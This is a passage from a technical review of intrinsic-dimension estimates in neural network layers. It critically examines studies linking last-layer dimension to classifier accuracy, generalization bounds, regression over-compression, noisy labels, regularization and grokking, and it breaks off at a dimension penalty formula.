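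Entropy and TwoNN differ on a rolled sheet because entropy describes the whole cloud and counts the directions in which it bends, while TwoNN responds only to the closest neighbours. In trained networks, this difference can be very large. Ansuini and colleagues compared VGG-16's last hidden layer with a synthetic Gaussian cloud that had the same entropy as the real representations, but a TwoNN estimate a hundred times higher. The spread of variance across straight directions therefore doesn't determine the TwoNN estimate, although the two may still rise and fall together from layer to layer.

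Another of their 2019 findings looks like a problem even for this weaker claim. The number of components needed for 90% of the variance didn't distinguish the trained VGG-16 from the untrained one, although TwoNN did. If TwoNN followed the spread of variance, this number should have differed too.

But the 90% count is a poor guide to entropy. Suppose one direction holds half of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally. Reaching 90% of the variance takes 81 components, and $e^S$ is 20. If 90 directions share all the variance equally, reaching 90% again takes 81 components, but $e^S$ is 90. A single dominant direction barely affects the count, and according to the strip account, the early layers remove such a direction. The trained and untrained networks could therefore have had similar linear dimensions and very different entropies. Ansuini and colleagues also rescaled every activation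 to the same variance before counting, though they report similar results without this step.

So the 2019 finding doesn't refute the entropy account, but nothing yet shows that the two are consistent. Schulte and Rügamer compared the two curves in pretrained networks. Computing the entropy in a VGG-16 with random weights would be a simple and much stronger test. If the account is right, the entropy should stay roughly flat where the TwoNN estimate does.

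The account also looks weaker for the later layers. In the attention heads that Basile and colleagues measured, the variance kept spreading out up to the last blocks, even as the TwoNN estimate fell. Schulte and Rügamer used the accumulated vector of a special token that summarises the image rather than the heads' outputs, so the results don't directly conflict. Still, the rise and the fall may have different explanations. The disappearance of a dominating direction can explain the rise, but the fall needn't involve a new dominating direction, because clustering or bending can also lower the local estimate while the variance stays widely spread.

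### Amino acids and colour codes

For networks that read tokens, Schulte and Rügamer have a more radical argument. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so only a countable number of finite sequences exist, and each layer turns them into at most a countable number of points. Every sequence that can occur has some probability $c$ above zero. However small a ball one draws around its representation, the ball contains at least that share of the data, so

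$$0\le\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\ln P(x,r)}{\ln r}\le\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\ln c}{\ln r}=0$$

The true dimension is therefore zero at every layer, so the Lipschitz theorem is trivial for such networks, and neither the rise nor the fall in the estimates can reflect a change in the true dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer state the result for language models and exempt images. They argue that, unlike with words, it makes sense to imagine something between two images, because light varies continuously and its conversion to digital values is a technical approximation.

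Proteins, like text, are finite sequences of discrete units, so the argument applies in full to ESM-2. Averaging the token vectors of each protein doesn't change this, because a countable set of sequences gives a countable set of averages. In the strict sense, the true dimension of ESM-2's representations is zero both at the peak and in the plateau, where TwoNN returns 5 to 7.

Image GPT is harder to classify. Its input is a sequence of codes from a set of 512, so the number of possible inputs is finite and the mathematics applies without change. The reason for exempting images also applies, at least partly, because each code stands for a rounded colour and real colours exist between any two of them. But the network receives the codes as separate symbols, so it has to learn from the data that, for example, two codes stand for similar shades of blue.

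The exemption comes from a choice about how to idealise the data, not from a mathematical difference. Each of the 150,528 numbers in an ordinary digital photograph can take only 256 values, so the set of all such photographs is finite too, and the proof would give a dimension of zero for every image classifier discussed here. We get a nonzero dimension only if we ignore the gaps between neighbouring values and treat the data as continuous above a certain scale.

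The same idealisation works for averaged protein representations, which at the input depend on little more than the proportions of the amino acids. A protein of 300 amino acids can have about $10^{30}$ different compositions, and changing one amino acid shifts the proportions by only a three-hundredth. A TwoNN estimate describes how the proteins vary at the distances between neighbours in the sample. In a sample of 6,300 proteins, the gaps between possible compositions are far too small to affect it. The compositions can therefore be treated as a continuous set with up to 19 dimensions, one fewer than the 20 kinds of amino acid because the proportions must add up to 1.

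## Comparisons between networks: final-layer dimension and accuracy

The late fall in estimated dimension ends at a different value in each network, and Ansuini and colleagues found that the networks where it ends lowest are also the most accurate. This is the main reason for linking the fall to accuracy. The last-layer estimates run from about 12 to 25, in or near the range where TwoNN is accurate, so the comparison avoids much of the estimation problems that affect the early layers.

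### The correlation across 14 ImageNet classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues compared the dimension of the last hidden layer with top-5 error in the same 14 pretrained networks as in the single-category profiles. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct category is not among the network's five highest-scoring ones. To estimate the dimension, they drew five new random samples of 2,000 training images from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They took 20 random subsets of 1,800 images from each sample and averaged the 100 resulting TwoNN estimates.

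ResNet-152 had the lowest estimated last-layer dimension, about 12, and AlexNet had the highest, about 25. The correlation between dimension and error was $r=0.94$ over all 14 networks and 0.99 over the five ResNets. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the last-layer dimension can indicate how well a network generalizes to images outside its training set, without a separate set of test images.

Random error in the estimates hardly matters here. With 1,800 points it is about 0.3 for a dimension of 12 and 0.6 for a dimension of 25. The small number of networks is a bigger source of uncertainty. A standard way to get an interval for a correlation is to transform it to

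$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$ for $N$ networks. With $r=0.94$ and $N=14$, $z$ is 1.74 and its standard error 0.30. The 95% interval for $z$ is then 1.15 to 2.33, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.82 and 0.98. For the five ResNets the same calculation gives 0.85 to 0.999.

These intervals wrongly treat the networks as independent draws. The eight VGGs are four designs, each with and without batch normalization (a step that rescales activations), and the ResNets are one design at five depths. If the 14 networks carried only as much information as six independent ones, the interval would widen to between 0.54 and 0.99. That would still indicate a positive correlation, but its strength would be quite uncertain.

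AlexNet also has a much higher error than the other 13 networks, and one extreme point can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Thirteen networks with no correlation, plus a fourteenth five standard deviations above their mean on both measures, would give $r=0.66$. But AlexNet can't explain the whole correlation, because Ansuini and colleagues also found tight correlations within the ResNets and within each of the two groups of VGGs.

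The way the images were sampled could also give a better classifier a lower estimate, even if the number of directions in which the points vary stays the same. With 1,800 images from 1,000 categories, an image has on average only 1.8 others from its own category, and about 30% of images have exactly one. If a network groups categories tightly, that one image is likely to be the nearest neighbour, and the second neighbour comes from another category further away. This raises the ratio of the two distances, $m$, and lowers the estimate. If the estimate would otherwise be 20, $\ln m$ averages 0.05, and doubling that average for 30% of the images lowers the estimate to 15.4.

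This effect is probably small for VGG-16. Its estimated dimension stayed stable in samples of up to about 10,000 images, a size at which each image has about ten others from its category. But Ansuini and colleagues report this check only for VGG-16, and the correlation depends on differences between networks.

### Fifty training runs of one network

Ansuini and colleagues found no link between low last-layer dimension and high accuracy among copies of a single network. They trained a VGG-16 50 times on CIFAR-10, each time from different random weights, and the correlation between dimension and accuracy was $-0.003$. They think this is because the accuracy hardly varied from run to run.

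That is a fair reply, and it is possible to work out how much it explains. Suppose that dimension depends on accuracy in the same way among the copies as among the 14 networks, with the same scatter around the line, but that accuracy varies only $u$ times as much. A correlation of $r$ then shrinks to

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.94 would fall to 0.27 if the spread in accuracy were one tenth as large, and to 0.14 if it were one twentieth as large. The 95% interval for the 50 runs is $-0.28$ to 0.28, so either value would be compatible with the result. Detecting a correlation of 0.14 four times out of five would take about 400 runs. Ansuini and colleagues don't give the spread in accuracy, and errors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet aren't on the same scale, so $u$ can only be guessed. One twentieth seems reasonable, because copies of a network trained in the same way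 usually end up with very similar accuracies.

The null result therefore doesn't refute the correlation across architectures, but it limits the proposed use of dimension as a substitute for test images. With a correlation of at most 0.28 in either direction, last-layer dimension accounts for no more than about 8% of the variance in accuracy between copies, so it would be of little help in choosing the best one.

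### Depth, width and overall quality

Ansuini and colleagues infer from the 50 runs that differences in accuracy between well-trained networks come mostly from their architectures. This makes the correlation across architectures harder to interpret, because the architecture may determine both the accuracy and the dimension.

In the ResNets, both the error and the last-layer dimension fall as depth increases from 18 to 152 layers. Their correlation of 0.99 could arise because a lower dimension improves accuracy, because extra layers separately lower both error and dimension, or because extra layers improve accuracy and the better grouping of categories lowers the dimension estimate. Comparing five networks that differ steadily in depth can't distinguish these explanations. Anything else that changes steadily with depth, such as the amount of computation per image, would also correlate strongly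 with the error.

Width is a less convincing explanation for the correlation, because it has no consistent relationship with dimension. The last hidden layer has 512 activations in the two shallowest ResNets, 2,048 in the three deeper ones, and 4,096 in AlexNet and the VGGs. Within the ResNets, the wider layers have lower dimensions, but AlexNet has one of the widest layers and the highest dimension. The last hidden layer of a ResNet also averages activations over all positions in the image, whereas in a VGG it is fully connected. Averaging alone can lower the estimated dimension, so comparisons between the families are less reliable than comparisons within them.

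The estimator's errors may also differ between networks. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* tests an estimator that combines distances with angles on synthetic data that vary in 70 directions, where the points also differ randomly in their overall distance from the centre. The estimator returned 22.8 on these data and 71.9 after the known differences in scale were divided out. Unnormalized activations in neural networks also vary in overall size. TwoNN uses no angles and may not err by the same amount, but it could still give two networks different estimates partly because one produces activations of more uniform size.

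The last possibility is that some networks are better than others in many ways at once. A good training recipe can produce accurate predictions, tightly clustered categories and a low last-layer dimension without the low dimension contributing to the accuracy. Matching networks by accuracy, depth and type of last layer would help to test this, but 14 networks are far too few.

### Thirty-three self-supervised models

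*IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) is a newer, larger and more varied comparison, covering 33 image models trained without category labels. They include ResNets and vision transformers from 14 training methods, some of which match images with captions. Mordacq and colleagues measured each model's accuracy by linear probing, which keeps the trained network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its representations.

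They also used a different estimator. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of straight links that connects all the points in a cloud. The typical link among $n$ points in $d$ dimensions has a length proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, and there are $n-1$ links, so the total length grows as

$$\text{length}\propto n^{(d-1)/d}$$

The slope $m$ of the logarithm of the length plotted against the logarithm of $n$ gives the estimate $d=1/(1-m)$. A slope of 0.90 gives 10 dimensions and a slope of 0.95 gives 20, so high estimates are as sensitive to small errors here as they are with TwoNN. Mordacq and colleagues chose the method because it depends less on how the points are spaced. They show that TwoNN fails on points spaced evenly along a spiral. Each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio of their distances approaches 1 and the estimate goes to infinity. This is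 an extreme case, but some self-supervised methods do push representations apart.

On ImageNet and three other datasets, models with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate. Spearman's rank correlation was about $-0.8$ and Kendall's about $-0.6$. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of $-0.6$ means that the model with the lower dimension was more accurate in 80% of pairs of models. The relation also held when Mordacq and colleagues measured dimension on ImageNet and accuracy on other datasets. Models trained with captions, such as CLIP, were the clearest exceptions.

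This is good evidence that the 2019 correlation wasn't specific to TwoNN or to supervised convolutional networks. But many of the 33 models are larger and smaller versions of the same design, so overall model quality confounds the correlation as much as before.

Mordacq and colleagues then tried to use intrinsic dimension to choose between versions of a model trained with different settings. For each of three training methods, they picked the version with the lowest dimension and compared this approach with RankMe, an older criterion that picks the version whose representations spread most evenly over linear directions.

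| Training method | Accuracy of the candidates, worst to best (%) | Lowest dimension (%) | RankMe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5 to 69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| DINO | 48.4 to 69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| I-JEPA | 49.0 to 66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 |

Choosing the version with the lowest dimension avoided the bad versions in all three cases and found nearly the best one for I-JEPA. This method was less dependable when the candidates had similar accuracies. Among VICReg models that differed only in learning rate, accuracies ranged from 62.2% to 66.5%, and the model with the lowest dimension scored 62.3%. Among I-JEPA models with a similar spread, the model with the lowest dimension was the most accurate. Mordacq and colleagues acknowledge that ranking is harder when accuracies are close, which is consistent with the lack of correlation among the 50 copies of VGG-16.

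RankMe's success for VICReg is compatible with the other criterion, which favours low intrinsic dimension. RankMe gives a higher score when the whole point cloud spreads along more straight directions, so it measures linear dimension. A representation can have a high linear dimension and a low intrinsic one, as VGG-16's last hidden layer does.

### A bound on the generalization gap

None of these comparisons explains why a low dimension would help. One proposed reason is that a low-dimensional cloud is easier to cover with a limited number of examples. In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use this idea to bound the generalization gap, the difference between a network's average loss over all possible inputs and over a sample. The loss measures how bad a prediction is.

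When a trained network with fixed weights processes a sample of $n$ inputs, each layer represents the sample as a cloud of $n$ points. All possible inputs together form a much denser cloud, the population. The first step in the argument is to estimate the distance between the two clouds. If the population is sand spread over a surface and the sample is $n$ equal piles, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand can travel to form the piles. If the surface is a $d$-dimensional cube and the piles are evenly placed, each pile collects the sand from a cell of side $n^{-1/d}$, so this distance is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. Weed and Bach proved in 2019 that essentially the same rate holds for random samples from much more general distributions, provided that $d$ is above 2.

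The next step uses the distance to bound the difference in loss. If a function changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance, then moving a point by a distance $w$ changes the function's value by at most $Sw$. The function's averages over the two clouds therefore differ by at most $S$ times the Wasserstein distance between them. Here the function is the loss, calculated from the representation. Its sensitivity $S$ depends on how much the later layers can amplify a small difference and on how steeply the loss changes with the output.

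Category labels cause a complication because they jump from one value to another. Yu and colleagues replace each label with the best prediction that anyone could make from the representation, which they assume varies smoothly. The replacement adds a term $B_k$ for the mismatch. Leaving out terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ and an arbitrarily small addition to the dimension, the bound at layer $k$ is

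$$R\le\hat R_n+S_k\,C_k\,n^{-1/d_k}+B_k$$

where $R$ is the average loss over the population, $\hat R_n$ the average over the sample, and $C_k$ a constant that depends on the shape of the cloud. At the output there are no later layers left to amplify anything. Yu and colleagues argue that this is why the dimension near the end of a network predicts performance so well.

The rate term $n^{-1/d}$ for $n = 50,000$ inputs is 0.41 at ResNet-152's dimension of 12 and 0.65 at AlexNet's dimension of 25. Halving the term requires $2^d$ times as many inputs, or about 4,000 times as many in 12 dimensions and 34 million times as many in 25. Reducing the 25-dimensional term to 0.41 would require about six billion inputs.

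### What the bound leaves open

The real gap can lie anywhere below the bound, and the constants can differ between networks. If $S_kC_k$ is 2 in a network of dimension 12 and 1 in a network of dimension 25, the products are 0.82 and 0.65, so the network with the higher dimension has the smaller bound. These constants are unknown for the networks in question, so the bound doesn't predict which of two networks will generalize better. The bound is also simplest at the output layer, which is one set of weights after the last hidden layer that Ansuini and colleagues measured.

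A more serious weakness is that the bound isn't needed in the situation it covers. The proof requires a fixed network and inputs drawn independently of its training. For such inputs, the average loss converges to the population average at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the population average exceeds the average over 50,000 inputs by no more than 0.0055. This is far tighter than any bound with a rate term of 0.41. Generalization is hard to explain because a network adapts to the same examples used to calculate its training loss. Yu and colleagues point out that training examples would violate their assumption of independence, but their main text calculates the measured gap from training and test losses.

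The bound also uses a true dimension, defined in the limit of very small distances, and Schulte and Rügamer showed that the usual estimates needn't follow it. Because there are only finitely many digital photographs, Weed and Bach's version of dimension, which can't go below 2, is 2 at every layer of every network, so the bound, taken literally, can't distinguish ResNet-152 from AlexNet. Using estimates of 12 and 25 requires assuming that the rate at the distances between sampled images follows the estimated dimension. That may well be roughly true, but it isn't part of the theorem.

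### Tests of the bound

Yu and colleagues first checked the rate by training autoencoders on MNIST with codes of 16 to 512 numbers and measuring the Wasserstein distance between two samples of codes. As the theory predicts, the distance grew with the estimated dimension for a fixed sample size and shrank as the sample grew for a fixed code length. The growth with dimension is weak evidence, however, because longer codes can increase all distances. For example, two random points in a cube of side 1 are typically 5.7 times as far apart in 512 dimensions as in 16.

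They then adapted five ImageNet-trained ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated the dimension near the output separately for each category, using 500 images per category for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. Each category in each network gives one data point, for a total of 50 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, categories with a higher dimension had a larger generalization gap.

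The 50 points come from only five networks, all tested on the same categories. If photographs of cats vary more than photographs of ships, cats could have both a higher dimension and a larger gap in all five networks. The result would then reflect how hard the categories are rather than how good the networks are. Because the networks share categories, the points also contain much less information than 50 independent ones would.

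Yu and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood estimator and varied the number of neighbours from 100 to 500 for CIFAR-10 and from 20 to 100 for CIFAR-100, so the largest neighbourhoods took in practically the whole category. The correlation with the gap became stronger as the neighbourhood grew. They conclude that the global dimension of a category predicts generalization better than the local one. This may be a useful finding, but it fits poorly with a theorem about very small distances, because estimates from neighbourhoods this large describe the overall shape of the cloud.

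Yu and colleagues compared final-layer dimension with accuracy in two groups of larger models. The first was ten ConvNeXts, a more recent family of convolutional classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 82.9% to 88.6%. The second was 12 language models, with accuracies from 60.0% to 91.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They describe a strong correlation between lower dimension and higher accuracy in both groups. They had no access to the training losses, so they could not measure the gap that the bound concerns. The more accurate ConvNeXts are mostly larger and include the models trained on the biggest image collections. Among the language models, the smallest scored 60% and the next one 82%, so a single weak model may again account for much of the correlation, as AlexNet could in 2019.

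In a ResNet-152, the correlation between dimension and generalization was fairly weak in the early layers and rose markedly after layer 140. This supports Ansuini and colleagues' choice of the last hidden layer and means that a low dimension estimate halfway through a network is a poor guide to the network's performance.

Yu and colleagues also varied the dimension to see how the generalization gap would change. They trained a small fully connected network several times, reducing the width of its third hidden layer from 100 units to 10 in steps of 10. (The main text gives the data as CIFAR-10 and the appendix as MNIST; the network's 784 inputs match MNIST.) Narrower layers had a lower estimated dimension, but the generalization gap didn't shrink consistently. The bound may explain this, since the later layers' possible amplification increased as the dimension fell.

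This evidence for the trade-off is more limited than Yu and colleagues suggest when they call it causal. They calculated the amplification by multiplying the largest stretching factors of the separate weight matrices, which gives an upper limit, and the network's actual amplification may be far below it. Changing the width also changes both quantities, so the experiment can't isolate either of them. It does show that forcing a layer into fewer dimensions doesn't necessarily make a network generalize better.

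### Regression networks and excessive compression

In regression, a network predicts continuous quantities, such as the forces a robot should apply at its joints. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* that a low last-layer dimension can make such networks perform worse.

Researchers trained networks to imitate recorded expert control of simulated robots and to predict sets of numbers computed from images. They varied the layer widths and regularization strength, and used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the last hidden layer and of the targets (the correct answers in the data). For HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, the network predicts six joint forces, but the estimated dimension of the targets is 5.27 because the forces are partly coordinated.

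When the last-layer dimension was below that of the targets, the error was high on both training and test data, and it grew as the dimension fell further. Andriopoulos and colleagues call these networks over-compressed. Above the target dimension, the result depended on the data:

| Task | Values to predict | Target dimension | Training examples | Last-layer dimension with the lowest test error |
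|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 5.27 | 1,000 | near the target dimension |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 5.27 | 20,000 | above it |
| Humanoid robot | 17 | 9.85 | 1,000 to 50,000 | near the target dimension |
| Humanoid robot | 17 | 9.85 | 100,000 to 500,000 | above it |
| Numbers from MNIST images | 25 | 8.02 | 50,000 | above it |
| Numbers from CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 9.51 | 50,000 | near the target dimension |

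Andriopoulos and colleagues explain that a network with few examples uses the extra dimensions to memorize chance details of its training data, but that with plenty of clean data they do no harm and the fit keeps improving. The results for the two robots support this well, since the main change within each task is the number of examples. The image results are less clear. Andriopoulos and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 targets noisy because they come from a network trained on other photographs and reflect details such as lighting, but don't measure the noise, and the tasks also differ in other ways.

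These dimensions are mostly below 10, so the estimates are more trustworthy than those for ImageNet classifiers. Andriopoulos and colleagues also found the pattern in the behaviour of a cheetah robot controlled from camera images. They ran each trained controller 100 times in the simulator. The target dimension was 6.00, and performance peaked when the last-layer dimension was close to 6. Controllers with nearly equal prediction errors sometimes performed very differently, so the dimension added useful information beyond prediction error.

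Compression goes too far when the last layer has fewer dimensions than the answers. A smooth map from an $m$-dimensional surface can't cover an $n$-dimensional one if $m<n$, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper leaves almost all of the paper untouched. The network therefore can't produce some correct answers, whatever its final weights are. This guarantees some error but not a large one, because a long enough curve can pass close to every point on the sheet. The large errors in the experiments suggest that the trained networks don't find such curves, or that a penalty on large weights prevents them from doing so.

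That penalty can itself remove dimensions. Andriopoulos and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which the last-layer representations can take any values during training, with one penalty on their size and another on the size of the final weights. If the product of the two penalties exceeds the variance of the targets along some direction, the best solution ignores that direction. For example, if the targets have variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 along three directions and the product is 0.04, the representations keep the first two directions and drop the third. When the targets are forces that control a robot, those along the third direction may be small but still matter for keeping it upright.

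Classification has no comparable lower limit on dimension, because the representation does not need to vary within a category. A classifier can map every koala photograph to the same point and still name the category correctly. Lower dimension is therefore plausibly better over a much wider range in classification than in regression.

The contrast between classification and regression is less firmly established than the theory suggests. For classification, Andriopoulos and colleagues rely on earlier work, mainly the correlation across 14 different architectures. For regression, they changed the settings of similar networks on one task at a time. Yu and colleagues did something similar with a classifier by narrowing one layer, and a lower dimension didn't reliably help there either.

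## Experiments that change the labels, the regularization or the training time

When researchers compare finished networks, the networks differ in design as well as last-layer dimension. Researchers can instead keep the architecture and the images the same and change only the labels, the strength of regularization or the number of training steps. If the dimension then changes, the altered setting is the likely cause. Accuracy usually changes too, but these experiments alone don't show that the change in dimension caused the change in accuracy.

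### Training on shuffled labels

Ansuini and colleagues took the small network from their brightness experiment and trained it on MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels, so one image of a 3 might be labeled 8 and another 1. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, the network can memorize its training examples but can't learn anything that helps with new digits.

Training error reached zero, while test accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%. The estimated dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network and in the output layer almost reached the upper limit set by that layer's 10 units. When the same architecture was trained with correct labels, the dimension fell toward the output.

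This is roughly what one would expect. Two very similar digits usually have the same correct label, so a network can represent them in nearly the same way. After shuffling, their labels differ about nine times in ten, so the network has to represent them differently, using small details of handwriting that a network trained on correct labels can discard.

The architecture and the images are therefore not enough to produce the fall in intrinsic dimension in the later layers, and a network can fit its training data perfectly without that fall. But the experiment can't show that a high dimension harms accuracy on new images, because random labels can't be predicted from any representation.

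Ansuini and colleagues also changed the training procedure. They trained the network with shuffled labels for 500 passes through the data with momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next, and the network with correct labels for 200 passes without it. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because they trained the network for the brightened digits for 5,000 passes with the same momentum and its dimension still fell in the later layers.

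### Partly wrong labels

In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied a less extreme case by replacing 40% of the training labels with random incorrect ones. They trained a 5-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a 12-layer one on CIFAR-10, and tracked the dimension of the layer before the output as training progressed. They used a maximum-likelihood estimator on random batches of 128 images and averaged the results over 1,280 test images.

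With correct labels, the dimension fell while accuracy rose, then both levelled off. With 40% wrong labels, the dimension also fell at first, though less, and test accuracy rose. Then the dimension climbed and test accuracy dropped as the network memorized the wrong labels. Ma and colleagues saw similar trends in dimension with other networks on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

Ma and colleagues argue that the local dimension climbs because the network has to accommodate outliers created by wrong labels. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck". Early in training, the network places it among the other cats. To reproduce the wrong label, the network must later move it toward the trucks, where it is an outlier because it still differs from them in most respects. This explanation is plausible, but they do not derive it mathematically.

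They also built a training method, D2L, that reacts to the climb. When the dimension rises more than two standard deviations above its recent average, the method restores the weights from the previous pass. From then on it replaces each given label $y$ with a mixture of that label and the network's own prediction $\hat y$:

$$y^*=\alpha y+(1-\alpha)\hat y,\qquad \alpha=\exp\left(-\frac{i}{T}\cdot\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}}\right)$$

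Here $i$ is the current pass, $T$ the total number of passes, $d_i$ the current dimension and $d_{\min}$ the lowest dimension so far. The table gives test accuracy (%) under ordinary training, D2L and forward correction, an older method that adjusts predictions for how often labels are wrong.

| Images | Correct labels, ordinary | Correct labels, D2L | 40% wrong, ordinary | 40% wrong, forward correction | 40% wrong, D2L |
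|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.3 | 68.5 | 94.9 | 98.5 |
| SVHN | 90.1 | 90.3 | 62.9 | 79.1 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

The gains over ordinary training are large, and the D2L networks also ended with a lower dimension. But D2L directly changes the labels, not the dimension, and the formula for $\alpha$ depends more on time than on dimension. Halfway through training, $\alpha$ is 0.61 if the dimension is at its minimum and 0.55 if it is 20% higher. At the end of training, these values are 0.37 and 0.30. The dimension estimate is therefore mainly useful for deciding when to stop trusting the labels. On CIFAR-10, forward correction does almost as well without using the dimension.

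A low dimension can also accompany poor learning. When 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, one of the competing methods produced a low dimension and a low test accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute this to underfitting.

### A rise without memorization

A rise in dimension does not always mean that a network has begun to memorize, so it cannot reliably warn of overfitting without a test set. Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with correct labels. Over a full training run, the dimension rose in the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones. To see the beginning more clearly, they trained the network again with a learning rate of 0.005 instead of 0.1 and measured the last hidden layer at short intervals during roughly the first seven passes through the training data. Its dimension dropped sharply and then slowly rose, with negligible overfitting.

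This doesn't contradict the results with noisy labels, because only those networks had wrong labels to memorize. But it means a rise can have more than one cause. A rule that ended training at the first rise would have stopped this network within a few passes. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the last-layer dimension isn't always a reliable sign of overfitting and that its reliability may depend on the architecture and the data.

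*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) reports a similar pattern for another measure of local dimension, which reflects how unevenly variation is spread over directions. The measure fell as the training loss approached zero, then changed unpredictably as training continued. These later changes didn't follow the sharpness of the loss, which is how steeply it rises when the weights change slightly. The fall therefore seems more consistent while a network is still learning its training examples than the changes that come later, although in ESM-2 the plateau kept falling slightly until late in training.

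### Dropout and weight decay

Regularization is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its examples. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, and weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Brown and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 16 dropout rates, from 5% to 80%, and 25 strengths of weight decay, varying one method at a time. All the networks classified their training images perfectly, so differences in validation accuracy, the accuracy on images kept out of training, reflect differences in generalization.

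Stronger regularization lowered the TwoNN estimate for the last layer with both methods and on both datasets. The architecture never changed, so differences in depth or width can't explain this, though they might in the comparison of 14 ImageNet classifiers.

As regularization grew stronger, the last-layer dimension kept falling, but accuracy improved only up to a point and then fell. If accuracy depended only on the last-layer dimension, and lower were always better, accuracy would have kept improving. Regularization must therefore affect accuracy in at least one other way.

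Brown and colleagues think excessive regularization prevents the early layers from extracting enough features. In their networks, the intrinsic dimension always peaked after the first block, and the height of this peak fell rapidly once regularization was slightly stronger than optimal. The drop was steeper on CIFAR-100, where the network has to distinguish 100 categories instead of 10 and may need more varied features.

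They found that the ratio of peak to last-layer dimension tracked validation accuracy. This ratio can reveal excessive regularization. For example, suppose a moderately regularized network has a peak of 60 and a last-layer dimension of 12, while an excessively regularized one has 30 and 10. The second network has the lower last-layer dimension, but its ratio is only 3, compared with 5 for the first.

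The ratio of peak dimension to last-layer dimension was almost bound to rise with accuracy, because in the same networks accuracy was higher when the peak was higher and when the last-layer dimension was lower. A real test would apply the ratio to other architectures and datasets. The ratio also doesn't measure how far a network reduces the true dimension, which can't rise on the way to the peak. On the strip account, a lower peak could mean that the early layers had removed less of a dominating direction such as brightness.

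Dropout could lower the last-layer dimension whether or not it improves accuracy. Take an output $\sum_i w_ih_i$ computed from activations $h_i$ with weights $w_i$. Dropout at rate $p$ sets each activation to zero with probability $p$ and otherwise multiplies it by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps its average unchanged. The variance of the output is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2h_i^2$$

With a squared-error loss, this variance adds directly to the average loss. The sum is $s^2$ if one unit supplies the whole output $s$, but only $s^2/k$ if $k$ units each supply $s/k$. Training with dropout therefore favours copying a feature into many units, and copies don't vary independently. The factor in front of the sum grows from 0.05 at a dropout rate of 5% to 4 at a rate of 80%. A ResNet-18 with a classification loss is more complicated, but dropout probably has a similar effect there.

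Weight decay also lowers the dimension in the regression networks of Andriopoulos and colleagues, and it can easily harm them. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, raising the weight decay by as little as 0.0002 could push the last-layer dimension below the dimension of the targets. For two other robots, some networks had to predict two or three joint forces, but their last-layer points lay along a single curve. Greater depth or dropout could also cause this collapse with little or no weight decay. The same kind of regularization can therefore lower the dimension whether a network generalizes better or worse.

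### Late generalization on modular division

Brown and colleagues also examined grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Their task was division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 times 50 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. There are 9,312 possible questions, and each answer is correct for 96 of them.

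Sixteen two-layer transformers trained for up to 40,000 steps, with different weight decay settings and different shares of the questions used for training. Every network soon answered all its training questions correctly. In some, validation accuracy later jumped from chance to 100%, just as the estimated dimension after the second layer dropped suddenly. The lowest dimension during training averaged 8.53 in the networks that generalized and 16.16 in those whose validation accuracy stayed low.

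The gap between these averages is hard to interpret because the two groups also differed in weight decay and the amount of training data. More weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, and it may lower the dimension directly, as it did in the ResNets. The sudden drop within a single run is better evidence because the data and weight decay stayed fixed.

A switch from memorizing answers to computing them by a rule would explain both events. To memorize answers, a network must distinguish each question from the others. Once it uses a rule, it can give similar representations to the 96 questions that share an answer. The dimension would then drop because the network had learned the rule, and the drop would not have helped the network learn it.

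In some networks, the dimension rose before it fell. When Brown and colleagues trained a network on 15% of the questions with a weight decay of 0.01, the dimension spiked as validation accuracy began to improve, then settled below its earlier level. They suggest that the network was escaping from a local minimum, a solution that no small change to the weights improves. If so, the dimension may need to rise before a network can reach a simpler solution.

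### Penalizing or raising the dimension during training

In all of these experiments, the researchers only measured the dimension. To find out whether it affects generalization, researchers have to change it directly. Yu and colleagues did so crudely by narrowing one layer, and found no consistent benefit.

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, added a penalty on linear dimension to the training loss. Let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of a layer's principal components, and let $d^*$ be a target number of directions. The penalty for that layer is

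$$\lambda\sum_{j>d^*}\mu_j$$

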